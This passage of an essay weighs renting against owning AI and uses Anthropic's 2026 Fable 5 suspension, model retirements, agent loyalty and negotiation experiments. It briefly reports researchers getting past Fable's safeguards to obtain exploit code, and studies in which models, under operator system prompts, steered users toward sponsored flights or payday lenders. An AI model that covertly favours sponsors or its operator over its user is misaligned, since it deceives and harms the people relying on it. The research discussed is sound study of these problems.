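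The complaint had come from Amazon, which is also Anthropic's main cloud supplier. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, according to Sy and Hudgins of PBS. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the dispute for *The Wall Street Journal*, told Sy and Hudgins that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report also thought the government had overreacted.

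Access returned in stages, beginning on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations while Fable 5 stayed off (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after it was shut off. At that point, Mythos 5 was open only to American organisations that the government had approved (Newsday, 2026).

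When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often than before. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, most subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and after that they had to buy credits to use it.

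The harm to most people was small, since Anthropic's other models kept working and most customers went back to what they had used the week before. But a reviewer at the hardware site ServeTheHome, after only three days with the new model, had a software project "stopped in its tracks" because Opus was much less accurate at it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. The episode is weak evidence that ordinary people already depend on any particular model, but strong evidence for the second premise, since one letter was enough to remove a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

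It was also a fairly clear case of arbitrary power on the rules-based reading. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind, so neither Anthropic nor its customers could have looked up the standard beforehand. An executive order earlier that month had created a voluntary scheme to vet advanced models before release, but officials had not finished designing it. Ramkumar added that the government and Anthropic had been fighting for months over the military's use of AI, which left people asking whether the export-control order was about the technology or the company.

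On the control-based reading, the answer depends on nationality. American customers can vote, and their representatives can question the Commerce Department. The foreign nationals named in the order cannot vote in the United States, which puts them in roughly the position of Priestley's colonists. A German firm or a Brazilian student renting from an American company is subject to the power of both the company and the US government, and has little say over either.

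Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A republican would ask for much the same. Anthropic's consumer terms, which let it end a person's access at any time without notice, would not meet that standard.

### Retired models and changed terms

Providers also withdraw products on their own initiative, usually for ordinary business reasons. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, some of them describing GPT-4o as a friend, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. In late January 2026 the company announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and this time it went through with the removal. User protest had limited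 what OpenAI could do in August, but it gave little protection once the people who cared were a small minority.

Providers have the same power over people who own their agent software. On 3 April 2026 Anthropic announced that from the next day its flat-rate subscriptions would no longer cover use through outside programs such as OpenClaw. Subscribers who wanted to keep using Claude that way would have to pay by usage. Anthropic said it had not designed subscriptions for such heavy use, and agents that run all day do cost much more to serve than people typing questions. OpenClaw's users still had the program and its memory files on their own machines, and they could connect both to another company's model. Because they owned that part of the system, they faced a higher bill or a change of supplier rather than a possible shutdown.

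Anthropic also changed its privacy terms with Fable 5, requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. It conceded that the policy carried "real costs for us with customers".

### Objections to the argument

AI can fairly be compared with electricity, water and banking, which few people feel unfree renting, but the law treats those services very differently. In the United States, state commissions set the prices of most electric utilities, utilities must generally serve everyone in their area, and many states forbid them to disconnect homes in winter. European Union law gives residents a right to a basic bank account. Britain now requires banks to give 90 days' notice, with reasons, before they close most newly opened accounts. People can safely rent electricity largely because legislators took away most of the utilities'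 discretion, and nobody has yet done that to AI providers. Electricity is also the same whoever supplies it, whereas an AI provider can change the advice its customers get without telling them.

Republicans who accept this comparison would not necessarily want the state to supply AI directly. A public service would probably give people stronger rights of appeal than a private contract does, but it would also make them depend on a body that already taxes and polices them for help with their own affairs. *Republicanism* lists dependence on government aid among the tradition's worries.

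Competition may protect people better than regulation. In *Market Freedom as Antipower*, Taylor (2013) argues that republicans should celebrate competitive markets for the same reason they value the rule of law. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that a tradesman who lives off a hundred or a thousand customers is somewhat obliged to them all but "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them". Taylor contrasts this with a town that had one big employer, such as Butte, Montana, in the heyday of the Anaconda Copper Mining Company, where workers had to put up with a manager's whims because they had nowhere else to go. He argues that even an employer who may fire people without cause doesn't dominate them if other jobs are available and they can afford to leave.

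By that standard, the market for everyday AI works well. On 12 June 2026 a Fable user could switch within minutes to Opus 4.8, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to an open-weight model on any of several hosts. Competition works less well in two situations. The first is when leaving is hard because an agent has built up years of memory that the user can't take along. Taylor's later book, *Exit Left* (2017), argues that the state should help people pay to leave dominating relationships, and for AI the cheapest form of help might be a rule that makes memory portable. The second is when a government holds the power. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI announced that it would limit its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers for a while, at the administration's request. Two rival companies had restricted their newest models within two weeks because of the same government,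 so customers who wanted the most capable American models could not avoid the restrictions by changing companies.

The main challenge to the fourth premise is that owners also depend on others. They need chip makers, publishers of model weights and electricity suppliers. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, argues that developers dominate the users of AI systems partly through the systems' technical limits. Downloading a model doesn't remove those limits. Whoever trained the model decided what it would be good at, and fine-tuning at home changes only some of that.

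Most of these suppliers, though, can only withhold something the owner doesn't yet have, whereas a provider of rented access can take away what people already rely on. Google can't delete Gemma 4 from someone's desktop computer, and the model's Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. The difference would shrink if suppliers could control chips remotely, and the owner of a chip with a kill switch would be in much the same position as a subscriber. In 2025 US legislators proposed compulsory location checks for exported AI chips, and Nvidia publicly rejected the idea of building in a kill switch.

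Owning AI would have given people a weaker model than Fable 5, but one that no order to Anthropic could affect. They could not have kept Fable 5 itself running, because Anthropic never published its weights. A home model would have been no use to someone like the ServeTheHome reviewer, who found even Opus too weak.

Finally, most people don't want to maintain a computer system, and making them do it would not obviously make them freer. They would have to install updates, replace failed parts and notice when an agent had been tricked. On Pettit's account, people who choose to rent can still be dominated, since a person can freely choose a master. But non-domination comes in degrees, and it is one good among several. A pensioner who prefers a subscription to running a server at home may be sensibly trading some independence for convenience, particularly if leaving the provider is easy. The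 argument supports a right to own AI, and the practical means to do so, much better than it supports a duty to own it.

### Rights that could make renting safer

Most people will probably keep renting, so it matters how much of an owner's security the law or a contract could give them. The table shows how five measures, and ownership itself, would work in the three cases above.

| Measure | Government order against Fable 5 | Retirement of GPT-4o | Outside agents dropped from flat-rate plans |
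|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | No help, since the order took effect at once | Time to prepare | Time to find another model or the money |
| Fixed model version | No help | Postpones the loss | No help |
| Portable memory | Another model can take over | Another model can take over, with a different manner | OpenClaw's users already had it |
| Encrypted hardware | No help | No help | No help |
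| Right-to-compute law like Montana's | No help against a federal order | No help against a company | No help against a company |
| Own copy of an open-weight model | A weaker model keeps working | Nobody can retire the copy | The agent runs without a subscription |

Some customers already get advance notice. Anthropic promises software developers at least 60 days' warning before it retires a publicly released model. Users of consumer apps tend to get less, and GPT-4o's remaining users had about two weeks. EU consumer law goes somewhat further and lets people cancel without charge if a company changes a digital service in a way that harms them more than slightly. Notice makes a provider's power more predictable, but that alone doesn't satisfy republican theorists, who point out that an experienced slave can also predict his master. Still, a notice period that courts enforce does limit what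 the provider may do while it lasts.

A fixed version protects people from silent changes. Developers can usually ask for a dated copy of a model, which the provider promises not to alter, while people using an app get whatever the provider currently runs. The return of Fable 5 shows a gap in this protection. A classifier sits outside the model, so a provider can change which questions get an answer without changing the model's weights. A fixed version also lasts only until the provider retires it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it has not promised to keep them available to customers. A stronger rule would require providers to publish a model's weights when they retire it. Providers would object that this gives their work to competitors. For the most capable models, it would also mean that no one could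 recall the weights.

Portable memory makes it easier to leave a provider. Under Article 20 of the EU's data protection regulation, people can get the personal data they have provided to a company in a form that other software can read. Regulators interpret this to include data that a company observes, such as a search history, but not what it infers. That excludes much of what makes an agent's memory useful. A record that a user asked about trains to Leeds on four Fridays would be portable, but a note that she visits her mother most weekends and hates changing trains might not be. A rule written for AI agents would have to cover inferences too. Even then, notes written by one model may not work as well with another.

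Encrypted hardware can stop a provider from reading what its customers send. When the server starts, its chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. The customer's phone checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved software, and only then sends its data, encrypted so that only that server can open it. Apple has run a service like this, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024, and Meta has promised something similar for its Muse agent. The protection is good but imperfect. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted keys from widely used server chips with equipment costing under $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a provider always has.

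Encryption does not keep a service running, and it can conflict with monitoring for misuse. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule so that its staff could investigate attacks on Fable's safeguards, which they could not do if nobody at the company could open the data. A provider could run automatic classifiers inside the encrypted server, but its staff would find it harder to learn what the classifiers had missed.

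Right-to-compute laws limit government restrictions on computing. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, bars state and local governments from restricting the ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes unless the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This gives someone with a graphics card at home useful protection if the state tries to license or ban private AI. The act doesn't bind private companies or the federal government, whose valid orders override state law, and it doesn't provide anyone with a computer or an account with an AI service.

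The act also protects companies that own computers, and they own many more than individuals do. If a Montana city or state agency tried to require AI providers to give customers 90 days' notice, a provider could challenge the rule as a restriction on how it uses its own machines.

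## Whose interests an agent serves

Notice periods and portable memory help people keep an AI or leave it. They don't help someone whose agent works every day but books the more expensive flight because an airline pays the company that runs the agent.

An agent is loyal if it puts its user's interests first when they conflict with those of its maker, its host or an advertiser. Without such a conflict, loyal and disloyal agents behave alike, so users find it hard to tell which kind they have.

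### Loyalty, ownership and obedience

Owning an AI means holding rights over it, but whether it is loyal to its owner depends on how it behaves. Clients don't own their lawyers, yet the law requires lawyers to put clients first. Conversely, a person can own a copy of a model whose answers favour its developer's government.

Obedience is also different from loyalty. If a user tells an agent to renew their car insurance, an obedient agent renews it, while a loyal one first mentions that the premium has gone up by a third and that another insurer would charge less.

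*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) takes its standard of loyalty from agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as estate agents. Under this standard, all the benefits of an agent's work go to the person it acts for, as long as the agent stays within the law. Secret instructions from the company that deploys an AI agent could therefore breach the duty of loyalty. So could a developer's own definition of harmless behaviour, if it deprives the user of a benefit. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) gives the agent more room to refuse. The agent would turn down a request for advice on self-harm, but would answer a question about vaping and add a warning.

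People disagree about who should judge what is good for the user. A company that blocks a request "for your own safety" may be right, or it may be avoiding a lawsuit. Meta's view that alignment means serving each user's goals has the same problem, because what people ask for is sometimes bad for them.

### The case against platform agents

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish representatives, such as lawyers, who act for one side, from go-betweens, such as matchmakers, who move between both. They describe the big internet platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and set the rules of the market they run. A platform agent is an AI agent that such a company controls and designs to act in the company's interests.

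The researchers expect these agents to make familiar problems worse. Targeted advertising today mostly shifts average behavior across millions of people, but an agent that knows its user as well as a close friend does could influence that one person. People would also check less for themselves, because the agent would compare products and read the news for them. The company could also enforce its rules by building them into the agent.

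Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* that an agent can favor its platform over its user through small decisions. An agent that rebooks a missed flight has to choose which airlines to check and whether price or arrival time matters more. Each choice can look reasonable, but slight biases in all of them can add up to the result that suits the platform. They argue that better models wouldn't fix this, because a more capable model more effectively pursues whatever objective its developer gave it.

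Experiments show that chatbots can steer people towards sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, after secretly marking a random one in five titles as sponsored. On a search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people picked one, about what chance would give. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but didn't promote them, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote them, the figure rose to 61.2%, and fewer than a quarter of those users noticed any bias. Adding "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning lowered it only to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The stakes were low, though, and when offered a dollar in place of their book, people the chatbot had steered kept the book about as often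 as everyone else.

Models also often favor sponsors when instructions mention them. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study by Wu and colleagues with ten open-weight models. The sponsorship appeared in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model's operator places before the user's text. When told that a travel site had deals with certain airlines, the models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price in 46.9% of trials. When told to promote payday lenders to a user in financial trouble, they did so in 95.8%. The flight figure fell to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, but only someone who already suspects a bias would think to ask. The researchers did not expect that kind of savvy to protect the payday borrower.

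None of this shows that any large provider gives its assistant such instructions. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT shows some users of its Free and Go plans labelled ads below the answers, and Anthropic promises that advertisers will not influence what Claude writes. The case against platform agents therefore rests mainly on companies' incentives and how easily they could act on them without customers noticing.

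Charging users directly weakens those incentives but doesn't remove them. A provider that charges a flat subscription loses money on every extra minute its model spends on a customer's problem, so it has a reason to settle for a quicker answer. It may also have its own products to recommend.

As an alternative, Kapoor and colleagues propose agent advocates, which act only for their users. They expect small companies to build most of these agents, which could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They want governments to fund open models and computing power, and to stop platforms from blocking outside agents. They concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that platforms will probably offer more convenient agents, and that the companies building advocates will have the same profit motive. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that whoever ships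 the agent sets its defaults and could become the next gatekeeper. Two of them work at Huawei, which sells phones and would be well placed to ship such an agent.

### Four earlier tools

Several older kinds of software were also presented as acting for users where someone else had money at stake. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) traces four of them over more than two decades.

Ad blockers had the strongest start. Volunteers kept EasyList, a public list of advertising addresses and patterns that anyone could read, correct, or adapt. Browser extensions used it to stop ads from loading, and one of them, Adblock Plus, had perhaps 100 million users by the late 2010s. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began letting "acceptable" ads through and charging larger advertisers for this. In 2017 an industry coalition that Google had co-founded published its own definition of an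 unacceptable ad, and Chrome later enforced it for all users. Google then redesigned the interface that Chrome extensions use. Extensions could previously inspect and cancel each request as it happened, but under the new design, Manifest V3, they must give the browser a limited set of rules in advance. Google said this was for security and speed. uBlock Origin, a blocker that never accepted paid exceptions, still works fully on Firefox because Firefox kept the older interface.

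Spam filters began in much the same way, with volunteers publishing lists of abusive senders using criteria that people could dispute. From the mid-2000s spammers sent their mail through large networks of hijacked computers, and the volunteers' lists could not keep up. Big email companies did better with classifiers trained on data that only they held, and inboxes became much cleaner. But a small organisation whose newsletter never arrives usually can't find out why. The industry forum that sets the standards restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private.

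Users have never controlled recommender systems, which choose what people see on sites like YouTube and Amazon. Around 2012, YouTube switched from rewarding clicks to rewarding time spent watching. The change made misleading thumbnails less profitable and also increased YouTube's advertising sales.

Robo-advisers, which invest savers' money automatically, developed under existing laws on what financial advisers owe their clients. Audits from about 2018 to 2020 still found questionnaires in which some answers had no effect, and firms that put clients with the same risk rating into very different portfolios. Many firms also earned money from their own affiliated funds and from clients' idle cash.

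Gamba and colleagues conclude that people keep a say over such tools under three conditions: outsiders can see enough to judge what the tool does, users have infrastructure that the platform doesn't control, and there is a formal way to challenge decisions. Without these, choices about whose interests come first become technical settings that nobody can contest. Four cases, all centred on the United States and Europe, can't prove this, and the researchers accept that better classifiers or real security concerns explain some of the turning points. The spam case also fits their argument poorly, since most people would happily give up a say in filtering policy for a clean inbox.

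People ran ad blockers on their own computers, but the blockers still lost much of their power in Chrome because Google controlled the browser. An agent that people own and run at home would similarly depend on the shops, banks and websites it has to deal with.

The researchers see the same pattern forming around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools such as a shop's search function. Anthropic released it in November 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted it, and in December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation. The standard defines what counts as a tool, what data an agent may pass on, and who has to authorise it. Anyone can propose a change, and the maintainers publish their meeting notes. But a board of large paying members, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, controls the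 budget and the membership rules. User groups have no formal standing, and people harmed by a decision cannot appeal it. By contrast, the design principles of the W3C, which sets web standards, rank users above the people who build pages and browsers.

Gamba and colleagues want seats for user representatives, a way to appeal, and records of agents' actions that outsiders can audit. They think there is still time to make these changes because the standard is new and anyone can run their own software on it.

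### When an owned agent isn't loyal

Owning an agent removes the conflict of interest with a host. In the sponsored-flight tests, whoever ran the model put the instruction to favour an airline in the system prompt, and people who run a model at home write that prompt themselves. The tools the agent calls and whoever trained the model can still influence what it does.

Some of those tools already carry advertising. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, surveyed 101,363 openly accessible MCP connections in November 2026 and found evidence of ads on 0.57% of them, though the survey could not cover services that require a login. Only 9.3% of the ads they collected had an explicit "sponsored" label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. Such ads reach an owner's agent as easily as a subscriber's, because they arrive inside results that the agent requested.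 The researchers propose a standard label for ads in MCP, which the user's software could display even if the model did not mention the ad.

Biases in the weights are harder to find. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that models' descriptions of political figures differed by where the model was made and by the language of the question. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, ran several compressed models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, on a single RTX 5090 gaming card. When asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic in the Simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China, Nemotron answered yes with a probability of 0.91. The probability was 0.06 in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and 0.03 in English. Its answers to similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea did not vary by script.

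Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the subject, but the study identifies the exact model files, and anyone can repeat the test. The bias may not be deliberate. Nvidia is an American company, and Ko found that web pages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as pages in Traditional characters. Nvidia had said it tested the model for bias only in English.

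Developers in China work under rules that require some political slant. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gave models requests that differed only in the country. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the request concerned China, and the difference appeared among open-weight models too. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. An owner who speaks only English might not notice the difference.

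A model trained on a biased model's output may or may not inherit the bias. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that censorship in DeepSeek's R1 passed to models trained on its output. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the opposite result from CTGT, a San Francisco firm that trained a model on answers from the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and its results don't show why the censorship didn't transfer. Albergotti adds that nobody has produced solid evidence for American officials' worry about hidden backdoors in Chinese models.

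Owners have two advantages in dealing with bias. The model file on their disk doesn't change, so a researcher's finding about it stays true. They can also correct a bias once they know about it. Ko scored answers from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taipei's, and a four-sentence system prompt moved one model to at least +0.93 in all three scripts. Political bias is easier to detect than most because testers know which questions to ask. A slight preference for one bank's mortgages would show up only across thousands of answers, more than a single household ever sees.

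### Legal duties for providers

Lawyers, doctors and many financial advisers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act in the interest of someone who depends on them. They must avoid or disclose conflicts of interest and protect what clients tell them, and courts can impose heavy penalties if they don't. Chatbots give advice on the same subjects without this duty. Under Erickson's proposed rule, an assistant whose company took money from payday lenders would have to disclose that to a user who asked about loans. Erickson would place the duty on the companies that design and deploy the assistants, which is his answer to the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty. He answers the objection that the rule would be unworkable by arguing that law firms and medical practices could say the same of their own duties but manage to meet them.

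*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that the way AI assistants behave may already create a fiduciary duty to their users. On one established view, a person becomes a fiduciary by undertaking, in words or by conduct, to act for someone who then reasonably relies on that undertaking, even if the contract disclaims the duty. A company that builds an assistant to seem attentive and remember its user's troubles has arguably undertaken to act for that user. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant would meet this test after months of personalised use.

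A trustee who puts a client's money into a business she profits from has broken her duty even if the investment does well, because the conflict of interest is itself the breach. In the same way, a company would be in breach if it let the goal of keeping users engaged shape how it trains its assistant, whether or not anyone came to harm. It would have to eliminate the conflict or, if it couldn't, neutralise it, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant. If neither worked, it would have to stop the conflicted activity. Lange doubts that current training methods can cleanly separate the goal of engagement from that of serving the user, so some companies might have to stop using engagement targets.

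Enforcing this would take much more than a new statute. Users can't see why a company made a training decision, so they would rarely know they had a claim. Lange proposes audit trails and outside reviewers with no commercial ties to the company, who could inspect its training data and publish what they find. A provider would also have to look for harms that build up slowly across many conversations, which means watching its users more closely. Lange admits that this gives the company more power over them. Closer monitoring would also conflict with encrypted hardware, as monitoring for misuse does.

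Robo-advisers give a fair idea of what to expect. They owed duties to their clients and regulators could audit them, but firms could still favour themselves through default settings and the choice of funds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed rules on conflicts of interest in the algorithms themselves, then withdrew them in 2025 after the industry objected. Lange also notes an older dispute over the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to treat online platforms as "information fiduciaries". Critics, including Lina Khan and David Pozen, worried that the label might replace stronger measures, such as changing the business model that creates the conflict.

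Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may have nobody to hold to such a duty. Lange leaves open whether it would fall on the original developer, the person running the model, or neither.

Even a well-enforced duty would not resolve conflicts between users, which Lange leaves for later work. A law firm generally can't act for both a landlord and a tenant in the same dispute. A provider with hundreds of millions of customers will often have both as clients, and the same model may be advising each of them about the same rent.

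## Bargaining power in markets

A tenant with a loyal agent can still get a bad lease, because the landlord may have a better agent or the tenant may have nowhere else to live. Owning AI could help with both problems. It can give a household an alternative to a provider's AI services, and it affects how good an agent the household has when it buys or sells anything else.

### What an alternative is worth

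A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. The standard theory, the Nash bargaining solution, predicts that each side gets its outside option plus half of the surplus, the value the deal creates beyond the two outside options combined. As *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recounts, John Nash derived the solution from general principles in 1950, and Ariel Rubinstein reached essentially the same result in 1982 by modelling two people who take turns making offers and lose something with each delay.

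Suppose an AI service is worth $1,000 a month to a household, and its only provider spends $100 a month to supply it. The deal creates $900 of value a month. If neither side has an alternative and they split this evenly, each gets $450 and the price is $550. Now suppose the household owns a model that gives it $650 worth of help a month after electricity and upkeep. The deal then adds only $250 to that. The household gets $650 plus half of the $250, or $775, so it pays $225.

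| Household's outside option | Worth per month | Price | Household's gain | Provider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $550 | $450 | $450 |
| Own weak model | $50 | $525 | $475 | $425 |
| Own good model | $650 | $225 | $775 | $125 |
| Rival provider selling at cost | $900 | $100 | $900 | $0 |

After the deal, the household uses the rented service instead of its own model because the service is better. Owning the unused model still saves the household $325 a month. Each dollar the model is worth lowers the price of the service by 50 cents, so the saving shrinks steadily as the model gets worse, with no threshold at which it suddenly disappears.

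However, a $2,500 graphics card spread over three years costs about $69 a month, so a model that runs on it would have to be worth about $139 a month for the savings from bargaining to cover the card. Buying the card to run the weak model in the table, only to bargain for a lower price, would lose money.

The price also depends on whether the household can use its model while it bargains. If it can, it loses less from delay, and Rubinstein's approach gives the prices in the table. An alternative that the household can take only by ending the talks for good, such as a year's contract with someone else, sets a minimum on what it gets from a deal. Such an alternative changes the price only if it is worth more than the $450 the household would get anyway. One worth $650 would bring the price down to $350, and one worth $50 would leave it unchanged. A model already running at home is more useful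 in bargaining than an alternative of this kind.

Most people don't haggle over a subscription, because the provider posts one price for everyone. If 40 of 100 households like the one above owned the good model, the provider would keep all 100 as customers at $350 and earn $25,000. At $1,000 it would lose the 40 owners but earn $54,000 from the rest, so it would charge $1,000. The lower price would earn more only if at least 73 of the 100 households owned the model. With fewer owners, owning the model would protect those who had it but wouldn't lower the price for their neighbours.

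### Competition without ownership

A second provider can do more for a household than a home computer can. If the first provider charges $550 and another can supply the same service at a cost of $100, the second will offer $500, the first will respond with $450, and the price will fall towards $100. The household gets almost all the surplus without owning any AI. Buying a model as well wouldn't help, because only the household's best alternative affects the price.

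Real prices stay above that level. Providers have to charge more than the cost of inference to recover the cost of training and pay for their next model. A rival's service may also be worse. If it is worth $800 and sells for $100, the better provider can still charge up to $300. Having several sellers also does not guarantee that they will undercut each other. When Kimi K3 came out, most of the companies hosting it charged the same price as its developer.

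Open-weight models make this kind of competition easier because any host with enough chips can offer them, which benefits even people who never download a model. Owning hardware adds most to a household's bargaining position when competition has failed, whether because one provider dominates, demand exceeds the supply of chips, or a government has restricted several providers at once, as happened in June 2026.

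### When both sides send an agent

Most of what households buy is not AI but things like rent, cars and insurance. If AI agents negotiate these purchases, the side with the weaker agent may get a worse deal.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate the prices of real electronics, vehicles and homes over up to 30 rounds. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its own budget, and the seller's agent also knew an estimated wholesale cost. To measure the cost of using a weak agent, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they tested. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, sold to a weak model, the buyer paid 1 to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 had paid as a buyer. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from a weak model, the seller took in 7 to 14% less. These percentages are based on average payments, so expensive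 homes affect them far more than phones do.

Some of the weak agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a home graphics card, exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Several models revealed their budget when the seller asked for it, and some then paid more than the list price.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend, traded real belongings. Claude interviewed them about what they would sell or buy, and agents then did all the trading without checking back. There were four copies of the market. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods according to the results of one of the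 all-Opus markets, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its user roughly an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The employees barely noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Anthropic warns that Opus may also have found better opportunities, which would make the price differences overstate its advantage in bargaining.

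Later work also found that a company's stronger models negotiate better than its weaker ones, but a high rank did not guarantee a good result against other companies' models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a supplier agreed on a quantity of goods and a payment. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 35% of the surplus when it bought from the larger GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. Alibaba's best model, however, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to models from OpenAI and Google. A household choosing an agent by its general benchmark scores could pick a poor negotiator.

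In Liang and Xu's experiments, the instructions mattered more than the model. They told each agent how much both sides would lose from delay. In the GPT pairings, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when they were patient and the seller was not, and about 26% when the seller was patient and they were not. A person can set an agent's patience for free. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

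It is unclear whether households have a natural disadvantage as buyers. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 models captured more of the surplus when selling than when buying, but in Liang and Xu's tests, buyers got slightly more than half overall. Households also sell one very important thing, their work, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that a weak agent costs a seller much more than a buyer.

An outside option that an owner has paid for also helps only if the owner's agent uses it when bargaining. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested small OpenAI models on both sides of a house sale. The seller would take no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The researchers varied each side's alternatives and time pressure across six scenarios. When the prompt included details of the house, GPT-4o-mini's typical price was $225,000 in all six, whether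 the seller was in a strong position or a desperate one. The study included no large models, and newer models may do better. But if a household's agent behaved this way, owning a home model would not help the household get a better price from a provider.

### Access, quality and number

These experiments vary only the quality of the agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) treats quality as one of three ways people's access to agents can differ. Some people have no agent because they can't afford one, can't use one or live where no company offers one. Among people who have agents, some have better ones, and some can run far more of them.

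The number of agents each side can run may matter most between households and companies. A letting company could assign an agent to each of its 5,000 tenants, have it watch local rents all year and test which arguments work. A tenant with one graphics card can run only a handful of agents, and only when nobody else in the house is using the card. Having more agents can also partly make up for lower quality. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which several limited agents outperformed one better agent, especially when they used different models or tools, while extra copies of the same agent helped less and less. So a household might do better by running three different small models overnight than by running one of them three times.

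Open weights let anyone download the model, but people with more compute and more skill in setting it up still have an advantage. There is some evidence that software can narrow the gap. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate more than 25,000 times over business-school cases such as job offers. They also gave each model a program that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. Weak models improved a great deal and the best ones only a little. In one job negotiation, two copies of Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 75% of the greatest possible joint gain to 86%, close to the 87% that pairs of MBA students achieved. Software of this kind is easy to copy, so a household could own it even if it rents the model.

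### The case for cheap agents

People mostly don't bargain today, though much of the worry about unequal AI agents assumes they bargain well. They renew their insurance, accept a plumber's first quote and keep phone contracts that don't suit them, because finding something better takes time.

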